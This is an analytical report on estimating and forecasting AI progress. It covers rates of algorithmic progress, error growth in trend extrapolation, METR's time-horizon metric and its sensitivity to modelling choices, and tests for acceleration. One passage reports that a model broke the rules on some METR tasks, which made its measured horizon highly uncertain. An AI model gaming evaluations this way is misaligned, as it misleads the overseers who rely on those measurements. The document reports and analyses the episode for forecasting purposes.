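Their equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at a given date, and Whitfill objects to this assumption. Experiments with a fixed algorithm put β at around 0.37, while the historical data gave about 0.04. If selection bias caused the whole difference, the measured rate of progress in using data would be about nine times too high. If the same correction held for the overall rate, it would fall from 2.7x to 1.1x per year, because the factor divides the exponent. Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure and accepts that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Even so, the published interval of 1.8x to 6.3x doesn't allow for this kind of error.

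### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Pretraining loss misses most of what later training adds, as OpenAI's o-series models showed. Benchmarks do register those gains, but each covers only a narrow range of ability, and developers' models often reach the top of it within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their equation is

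score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b controls how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α_b at 1, a model one unit above it scores 73% and a model three units above it scores 95%. Epoch AI compares the method to chess, where players and puzzles can have ratings on the same scale.

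Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If models A and B took an easy benchmark and models B and C took a hard one, B's scores allow A and C to be compared. To ensure enough of these links, the researchers kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and they set them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The ECI uses the same method with different units.

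One estimate of algorithmic progress depends on k, the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute. Compute and algorithms improved over the same period, which makes their effects hard to separate, so the estimate takes k from families of models that share one training recipe and differ in size. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. With the effect of compute subtracted, capability at the frontier rose 0.297 units per year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

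The result depends heavily on those twelve models. If capability grows S units per year and training compute grows by a factor G, then

algorithmic progress = exp(S / k) / G

Ho, Denain and colleagues put S at 0.55. With G set to 4.5x per year, the formula comes close to their published results:

| Family used for k | k | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic progress by the formula | Published |
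|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 21x | 4.7x | 5x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 16x | 3.5x | 4x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 98x | 22x | 20x |
| Average | 0.168 | 26x | 5.9x | 6x |

Because k is in an exponent, lowering it from 0.20 to 0.12 raises the estimate about sixfold. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, their estimate ranges from 1x to 50x.

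The formula also shows that an estimate of algorithmic progress depends on the assumed rate of compute growth. If compute had grown 3x per year, the average k would give 8.8x instead of 5.9x. Kaplan's disclosure matters because if outsiders overestimated the compute of recent models, they also underestimated algorithmic progress over the same period. Eli Lifland handles this well in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, giving 6.3x per year on the condition that compute grows 4.5x. A forecaster who takes the two rates from different sources may count some growth twice or leave some out.

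### Catching up with an earlier model

A simpler approach is to pick a capability level and track the least compute that any developer has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and fitted a line at each of a dozen capability levels. The median fall in compute was 16x per year. An average weighted toward the levels Scher trusted most was 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

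Lines through so few points can be very steep. Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* post gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and which had similar performance with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models implies progress by a factor of 5^12, or 240 million, per year. In Scher's data, the line for a score of 45 has a slope of about 30,000x per year. Without that score level, the weighted average is about 25x per year.

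One reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. If a developer uses far more compute than necessary to reach a level first, the next developer to get there will seem to have made a huge advance. When Scher reran the analysis without either model, the weighted average fell to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The reader accepted that the two models were not the main cause, but still thought the method unreliable because its results varied so widely and depended on choices that shouldn't matter much. Recent models may also score well because developers tuned them to the benchmarks, or because the models use more compute when answering, which training compute doesn't include.

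Scher and the reader then disagreed more about the method than about the forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, used about 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Scher forecast that a year later a developer could match its score with 1.9×10^23 FLOP, or 20x less, and the reader forecast 3×10^23, or 13x less. Scher's 80% interval for the rate was 2x to 200x.

Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can learn from the leader's model through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The *Gradient Updates* post cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation saves no compute for a developer trying to build a model better than any that exists, because there is no better teacher to copy. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models for this reason,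 while Scher included them, arguing that developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones. Both choices are reasonable because the two studies address different questions.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found very different rates of progress within a single dataset. They analysed the scores of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression gives each major developer its own level of efficiency, which removes the part of Whitfill's selection problem that stays constant within a company. The improvement that all developers shared was equivalent to a 7.5x increase in compute between the first period and the last, or about 3.5x per year. But the smallest amount of compute with which a major developer reached a low fixed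 score fell 50-fold over roughly two years (about 7x per year), and nearly 8,000-fold (about 90x per year) when they included smaller developers.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the historical rate as 3x to 60x per year. The 3x comes from pretraining loss across all developers, and the 60x from the models that reached a given benchmark score with the least compute. The paper deals with the risk of dangerous models becoming trainable on small, unmonitored clusters, so the 60x catch-up rate is the relevant one, despite its noise. A forecast of the frontier needs a rate like that of Ho, Denain and colleagues.

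### Gains that depend on scale

All of these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements saved 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying their separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total at small scale was less than 100x, far short of 22,000x.

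Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the typical compute of notable models in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimated a total gain of 3,360x since 2012, or 2.1x per year. The switch to the Transformer and a correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more in larger runs.

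If the loss of each architecture falls as a power of compute, and the newer one has the larger exponent, the saving is itself a power of compute:

saving ∝ compute^δ

If compute grows by a factor of G per year, the saving grows by a factor of G^δ per year even if nobody invents anything. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers keep training the same kind of Transformer on ever more compute. Its algorithmic advantage over an LSTM grows 63% per year, which implies a δ of about 0.35 if compute grows 4.1x per year, as it does for notable models. Its advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at 2x, so the rate of progress by that measure is zero. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which older algorithm it is measured against.

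The evidence for this is only suggestive. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the main result extrapolates from them across several orders of magnitude. In the *Gradient Updates* post, Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 estimates, raised this objection to an earlier version. Ho also pointed out that capability had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. The experiments did not vary the data or cover reinforcement learning or any innovation after 2023. Ho nevertheless concluded that most existing estimates, including Ho's own, probably credit a steady stream of new inventions with some gains that came from scaling.

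### When matching numbers describe different things

Several estimates of algorithmic progress are about 3x or 4x per year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that three of them each have a different cause, so their similarity may not mean that they confirm one another.

Byrnes thinks the 3x figure for pretraining from 2012 to 2023 is mostly a product of the scale effect that Gundlach and colleagues found. In 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed 4x per year, and Byrnes suspects that this partly counts hardware twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and problems connecting them cut utilization from 60% to 40% of their top speed. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company may record a 1.5x algorithmic gain, but an outsider who estimates compute from the number of chips and a constant 60% utilization has already counted that gain. Byrnes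 has never trained a language model and is unsure how to interpret Amodei's remark.

The last figure, 3x per year, comes from a separate paper by Gundlach and colleagues on the price of running models, and excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes attributes this rate mainly to distillation, since each new frontier model is a better teacher for small, cheap ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the agreement among these figures as a reason for confidence and pools training and inference estimates into one baseline. If Byrnes is right about the causes, the agreement is a coincidence, and the rates could diverge as soon as one of the causes weakens.

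Estimates of nearly the same size can measure different things. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5x per year. Byrnes looks at the cost of matching GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, which fell about 600-fold over the same seven years. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software tuned to the hardware. On this breakdown, the improvement excluding cheaper hardware is 100x, or 1.9x per year, and the learning algorithms alone improved by only 1.3x per year.

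The main estimates compare as follows:

| Source | What the rate describes | Period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining loss, all developers | 2012 to 2023 | 2.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, measured against an LSTM | 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, improvement shared by all developers | 2022 to 2025 | 3.5x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Many benchmarks, frontier models | to 2025 | 6x |
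| MIRI | Many benchmarks, cheapest model at each level | 2023 to 2025 | 16x or 57x |

The estimated rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 models and model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematical reasoning the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising. The level of performance can matter just as much. In image classification, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that the estimated pace could vary about tenfold between an easy threshold and a difficult one.

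No public estimate covers later training properly, because laboratories rarely publish how much compute they spend on it. The *Gradient Updates* post puts the early gain from reasoning models at about 10x on some benchmarks, but that was a one-time gain, and there is too little data to convert it into a yearly rate. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish the training compute of models released since 2024. Publishing these figures would reduce the uncertainty more than another regression on public data would.

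### How much the choice changes a forecast

Suppose training compute grows 4x per year and a forecaster wants to know when effective compute will reach a million times today's level. If algorithmic progress is 3x per year, effective compute grows 12x per year and reaches that level in ln(1,000,000) / ln 12, or 5.6 years. If algorithmic progress is 6x per year, effective compute grows 24x per year and gets there in 4.3 years. Doubling the algorithmic rate brings the date forward by about 15 months.

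The size of the final training run changes more. If algorithmic progress is 3x per year, the run that reaches the target uses about 2,200 times today's compute, and at 6x it uses about 410 times. The slower rate therefore requires far more chips, power and money, and a forecaster should check that compute could keep growing 4x per year for that long.

If compute growth slows, whether algorithmic progress depends on it matters more than the choice between 3x and 6x. If compute growth drops to 2x per year from the start and algorithmic progress stays at 3x, effective compute grows 6x per year and reaches the target in 7.7 years. If instead the whole 3x came from innovations that save more compute in larger runs, progress slows too. Since 3 is 4^0.79, it falls to 2^0.79, or 1.7x, and reaching the target takes 11.1 years. This is an extreme case, because some innovations help at every scale,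 but it delays the date by more than three years while fitting the same historical record.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) combines better hardware, rising investment and better algorithms into a single growth rate for effective compute of about 10x per year, which it calls conservative. If training compute grows 4x to 5x per year, that leaves only 2x to 2.5x for algorithms. The combined rate doesn't show this split, so a reader can't tell which part to revise when new evidence about compute or algorithms appears.

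### What to state alongside the rate

A modeller who writes "algorithmic progress is 6x per year" should first say which measure of performance is held fixed (pretraining loss, the score on a named benchmark or the position on a combined scale) and at what level. The modeller should then say whether the rate describes the most capable models, the models that reach an old level with the least compute, or developers in general.

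The modeller also needs to define which training compute is being saved. It may include only pretraining or also reinforcement learning, and it may or may not include compute for the larger models that produced the training data. If newer models are allowed to use more compute per answer than older ones did, the modeller should say so, because some of the compute saved in training is then used at inference instead.

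Anson Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, notes that the extra compute 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024 may differ from the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching those of 2020. The two will differ if the saving depends on scale, so modellers should state the rate's reference algorithm and range of training compute as well as its observation window. They should also give the compute growth rate used to estimate it and say whether the rate of algorithmic progress would change if compute growth did. Modellers who expect AI-assisted research to speed up algorithmic progress should enter that as a separate assumption, since the measured rate already includes any help AI gave during the observation window.

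## How far a short record can be projected

Most of the growth rates above come from two to fifteen years of data, and forecasters use them to project five or ten years ahead. Such a projection can go wrong because growth varies from year to year and because the forecaster has only an estimate of the average rate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula that accounts for both sources of error and tested it on the cost records of 53 technologies.

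### A random walk with drift

Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity. In Farmer and Lafond's model, y changes each year by a constant drift μ plus a random shock with variance σ²:

y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the natural logarithm of the growth factor, so growth of 4x per year means μ = 1.39. Shocks are permanent in a random walk, so after a bad year, growth continues from the lower level and doesn't return to the old trend line. The regressions used for training compute assume instead that AI models scatter around a fixed line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

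To forecast τ years ahead, take the average change over the past m years and add it τ times to the latest value. The forecast error then has a variance of

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The σ²τ term is noise from the τ shocks still to come, and more past data can't reduce it. The σ²τ²/m term comes from not knowing the true rate, μ. The average of m noisy changes estimates μ with an error whose variance is σ²/m. The forecast repeats that error every year, so after τ years the error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large.

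| Years ahead | From 5 past changes | From 15 | From 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2σ² | 1.1σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 5 | 10σ² | 6.7σ² | 5.5σ² |
| 10 | 30σ² | 16.7σ² | 12σ² |

A five-year forecast based on five annual changes has an error variance of 10σ². Half of this comes from noise and half from uncertainty about the growth rate. With fifty annual changes, the variance is 5.5σ², only 0.5σ² of which comes from uncertainty about the rate. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the standard deviation of the error by only 26%. Uncertainty about the rate accounts for more than half the variance whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the record.

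Transistor costs, for example, fell by a factor of 1.65 per year in Farmer and Lafond's data, and the yearly changes in log cost had a standard deviation (σ) of 0.24. At that rate, the central forecast is a twelvefold fall over five years. One standard deviation of forecast error is a factor of 2.1 in either direction if the trend is estimated from five past yearly changes, and 1.8 if from fifty.

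A forecaster with a short record also has to estimate σ. In units of the estimated σ², the expected squared error is larger by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of changes in the record. The factor is 2 for five changes, which raises the expected squared error from 10 to 20, and 1.04 for fifty, which raises it from 5.5 to 5.7. With three changes or fewer, the expected squared error isn't finite.

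Measuring more often over the same period does little to improve the estimate of the growth rate, μ. The average change is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so the values in between cancel out. Twenty model releases in two years give a better estimate of σ than three would, but if shocks are permanent, they barely improve the estimate of μ.

### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each possible past date in each cost record. They estimated the drift from the previous five changes and forecast every later year up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as τ + τ²/m predicts, where τ is the horizon in years and m is the number of changes used to estimate the drift. But they were about twice as large as the formula gives for independent shocks.

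They attributed the excess to correlated shocks: a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. In the corrected model, each year's change includes a fraction θ of the previous year's shock, and a θ of 0.63 matched the observed errors. Their approximate formula then raises the variance in the five-year example from 10σ² to about 16σ² with five past changes, and from 5.5σ² to about 9.5σ² with fifty. Averaging the separate estimates for each technology gave a θ of only 0.25, so the higher value may also compensate for something the model omits, such as changes in the underlying rate.

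Longer records gave better forecasts. As the record length m rose from 4 to 16, errors fell roughly as expected if each technology improved at a constant rate. The records contained some clear breaks in trend, but not enough to make the method useless. For forecasts more than eleven years ahead, there was some evidence that progress was slower than predicted.

Knowing what drives a trend may not improve forecasts much. Wright's law predicts costs from cumulative production instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the law only slightly outperformed a simple time trend, and that the two methods usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts. Replacing the date with effective compute in an AI forecast may likewise do little to reduce errors.

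### Moore's law as a reference class

The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the best-known chart of AI progress with Moore's law, the regular doubling in the density of components on a chip, which held for more than 50 years. If AI trends are similarly durable, a forecaster could project them further than their short records alone would justify.

Hindcasts partly support projecting a trend without knowing what causes it. Farmer and Lafond used the same method to forecast progress in chemicals, solar panels and computer hardware, with no information about why any of them improved, and the trends were persistent enough for the forecasts to be useful.

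But they selected those technologies partly by outcome. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. These included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, and the cost of nuclear electricity rose about 14% a year. Someone forecasting from the middle of one of those records could not have known to leave that technology out. Moore's law is an even more selective example, since people cite it because it lasted.

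The technologies that improved fastest were also the least predictable. Across the sample, σ was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in logarithms. DNA sequencing improved fastest, with costs falling by a factor of 2.3 per year, and had a σ of 0.83. Training compute has grown faster than that. At 4x per year, the relation gives a σ of about 1.07. For a five-year forecast based on five yearly changes, one standard deviation would then be a factor of 30 in either direction. This estimate is only a rough guide, because it extends a relation about costs beyond the range of its data, but it makes the low noise of transistor costs a poor default for AI.

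The AI series also differ from one another. Hardware price-performance is a unit cost and belongs in this reference class. Training compute has grown mainly because developers spend more, and spending can't outgrow the available money indefinitely. Capability scores have no stable unit. Farmer and Lafond's formula for how errors grow is worth borrowing for all of these series, with σ estimated from the AI data, but the assumption that a trend will persist for fifty years is not.

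### How METR measures time horizons

The chart that newspapers compare with Moore's law comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The test suite used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

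METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times; for the others it uses estimates. A model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of length t:

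P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

If h is the 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. This implies a β of only 0.6, which means its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

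### The doubling time depends on the window

METR originally reported that the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Its Time Horizon 1.1 update (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and refitted the trend.

| Models from | Tasks | Doubling time | Interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | Original | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6x |
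| 2023 onward | Original | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6x |
| 2023 onward | Enlarged | 131 days | 107 to 161 | 6.9x |
| 2024 onward | Original | 109 days | not given | 10x |
| 2024 onward | Enlarged | 89 days | not given | 17x |

These figures all describe nearly the same models, yet the yearly growth factor at the bottom is almost five times the one at the top. Changing the tasks alone cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

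The hindcasts on other technologies support using the longest window, but METR's own experience is evidence against it. In a January 2026 note on the metric's limitations, METR put the increase in the nine months after the original paper at about sixfold, whereas doubling every 196 days would have given 2.6-fold. That gap is large for such a short period, although noise in the latest measurements may account for some of it.

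A trend fitted from 2024 covers only about two years, so in a four-year projection two thirds of the error variance comes from uncertainty about the growth rate. For a trend fitted from 2019, the share is about 40%. The 131-day doubling time is the most defensible central value because it uses the better set of tasks, covers three years and has a published interval. A forecaster should also show results for 196 and 89 days, and should choose the window before seeing what date it produces.

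Even a well-fitted doubling time may not carry over to longer tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was at about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so the windows from 2023 and 2024 both include this easy stretch, while a forecast made today covers only longer tasks. The recent doubling times are therefore probably somewhat too short for such a forecast.

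METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The same account gives the original plot's doubling time as four months. That figure matches the fit since 2023, not the line METR first published.

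### How modelling choices change the result

METR studied its method's modelling assumptions in March 2026, shortly after correcting a mistake in the method. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

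Easy tasks can distort the estimated horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had actually failed, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make it shallower. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

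METR also tried other curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the models' results on it. Predictions were best when all models' curves had the same steepness, which puts Opus 4.6's horizon at a little over 8 hours.

The choice of tasks matters even more. The estimate for Opus 4.6 drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks are counted. Most of the difference comes from a handful of public tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

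The human times are noisy too. About 80% of individual attempts by professionals fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. Overestimates are likely to be common among the longest tasks, because overestimating a task's length can put it in that group. METR had human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. To estimate how noise affects the horizons, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that Opus 4.6's horizon would be 25% to 40% lower without the noise, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

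Most of these corrections lower the measurements for the newest models and leave older ones nearly unchanged, so they also lengthen the doubling time, though not by much. Going from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023 to 12 hours in February 2026 takes 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.6 months. If the last value is 7 hours 11 minutes instead, there are 6.9 doublings, or one every 5.0 months. A 40% cut in the final measurement therefore lengthens the doubling time by only 11%, but it has a much larger effect on the starting point of a forecast.

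### An uncertain starting point

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence of the upper limit of its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artifact.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the time horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings still needed is log₂(167 / starting value), which is 3.8 from 12 hours, 5.1 from 5 hours and 1.3 from 66 hours. Counting from early February 2026 gives these dates:

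| Starting value | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | November 2027 | October 2028 |
| 12 hours | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 66 hours | July 2026 | October 2026 |

With a 12-hour start, the choice of doubling time moves the date by eight months. Moving the start from one end of its interval to the other shifts the date by 16 months at the faster rate and by two years at the slower one. A forecast of month-long tasks "by mid-2027", like Metavert's, corresponds to only one cell of this table. Both dates in the bottom row have already passed, but that doesn't rule out the 66-hour start, because METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long.

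Starting from the fitted trend line instead of the latest model can reduce the problem. Farmer and Lafond start from the latest value because they treat shocks as permanent, but an error in measuring one model doesn't carry over into the next model's ability. Metavert lists Gemini 3.1 Pro, also from February 2026, at 6.4 hours and GPT-5.4, from March, at 5.7 hours, so some of Opus 4.6's lead may be luck with particular tasks. METR tests all the models on the same tasks, though, so averaging over several of them can't remove the errors they share.

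Cheating by models adds uncertainty that the interval for Opus 4.6 doesn't cover. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. Metavert reports a time horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts those runs as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling.

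Several critics doubt that any of these values describes real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are contrived and its sample of human professionals is small and biased. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that extrapolations of METR's chart, such as the AI 2027 scenario, greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

Naam relies on data from inside AI companies, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports some of that data. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to those rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This is a crude fit to two groups of tasks, but the implied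 doubling time of five months is not far from METR's. The October horizon is much shorter than METR's 12 hours for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. If the horizon doubles every 131 days from 2.2 hours in October 2026, it reaches 167 hours around the start of 2029, about a year and a half later than if it starts from METR's 12 hours.

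## Deciding whether a trend has changed pace

On METR's current task set, time horizons have doubled every 131 days if the fit starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Either progress sped up around 2024 or the later window happens to contain a few unusually strong models. Forecasters who miss a real change keep using an outdated rate, but if they mistake a lucky run of releases for a change, they project that run years into the future.

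### Why a bent line always fits better

The simplest test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a break date τ:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here b is the pace before the break and c is the change in pace after it. In a LessWrong thread about METR's trend, *i m confused by the change in the metr trend*, one participant proposed checking whether a piecewise line fits better than a single line, and another asked whether that isn't always the case. The piecewise line has two more adjustable numbers, c and τ, so its squared error can never be larger than the single line's.

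Statisticians deal with this by penalizing extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for n data points, k parameters and a sum of squared errors RSS is

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n

and the curve with the lower value wins. With 13 models, a bend has to cut the squared error by about a third to be worth its two parameters. With 50 models, 14% is enough. Even this test is too lenient for AI data, because it assumes that each model's deviation from the line is independent. Several released models may share one pretraining run, and if shocks are permanent, as in Farmer and Lafond's random walk, a single lucky model lifts every point after it.

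Time after the break matters as much as the number of models. Suppose a capability index has been rising 15 points per year, models scatter about 3 points around the trend, and eight frontier models appear each year. The slope formula used earlier for training compute gives a standard error for the new pace of 10.5 points per year after six months and 3.7 after a year. A doubling to 30 points per year would therefore be hard to distinguish from no change at six months but clear at twelve.

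Forcing the two lines to meet cuts that error roughly in half, but it also makes a one-time jump look like faster growth. If the index jumps once by J points and then continues at its old pace, a joined fit over the T years since the jump gives an extra slope of about 1.5 × J / T. A ten-point jump a year ago would appear as 15 extra points per year, doubling the apparent pace.

### Eight curves compared by their forecasts

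Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids some of these problems by comparing how well different curves predict later models. It uses four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models five attempts and no external tools. The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric.

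| Curve | Equation | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two if the BIC favors a break | At most one change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, depending on p |
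| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers. Because the time horizon is expressed as a logarithm, the straight line means exponential growth.

For the ECI, the researchers compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its prediction error on models released in the following six months. They then repeated the process, adding one model to the fitting data each time, until no models were left, and preferred the curve with the lowest average error. They also scored forecasts of other lengths, from the next release to a year ahead, but had chosen six months as the main measure in advance.

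They repeated the comparison of curves with four versions of the data. One kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, one of them interpolated so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. They then removed observations one at a time (or a tenth of the series at a time, for daily data) and ranked the curves again. Any curve that ranked above the overall best curve in at least 5% of these reruns joined the set of best performers. In a series of 20 models, one such rerun is enough.

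Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of the four metrics, all except WeirdML. Across those three, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But on any single metric, several accelerating curves fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate.

Six-month forecasts can hardly distinguish these curves. Suppose two curves both rise 15 points per year today, but one keeps that pace while the other's pace increases by 5 points per year every year. After six months they are 0.6 points apart, well within the noise. After three years they are 22.5 points apart, or a year and a half of progress at today's pace. A forecaster can use the result to reject the old slow line, but it doesn't support choosing the hyperbolic curve over a faster straight line.

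The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Cross-validation guards against curves that are too flexible, but it doesn't remove this advantage. In April 2026, the researchers knew that reasoning models had arrived and included a curve for them, which nobody could have done in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1.

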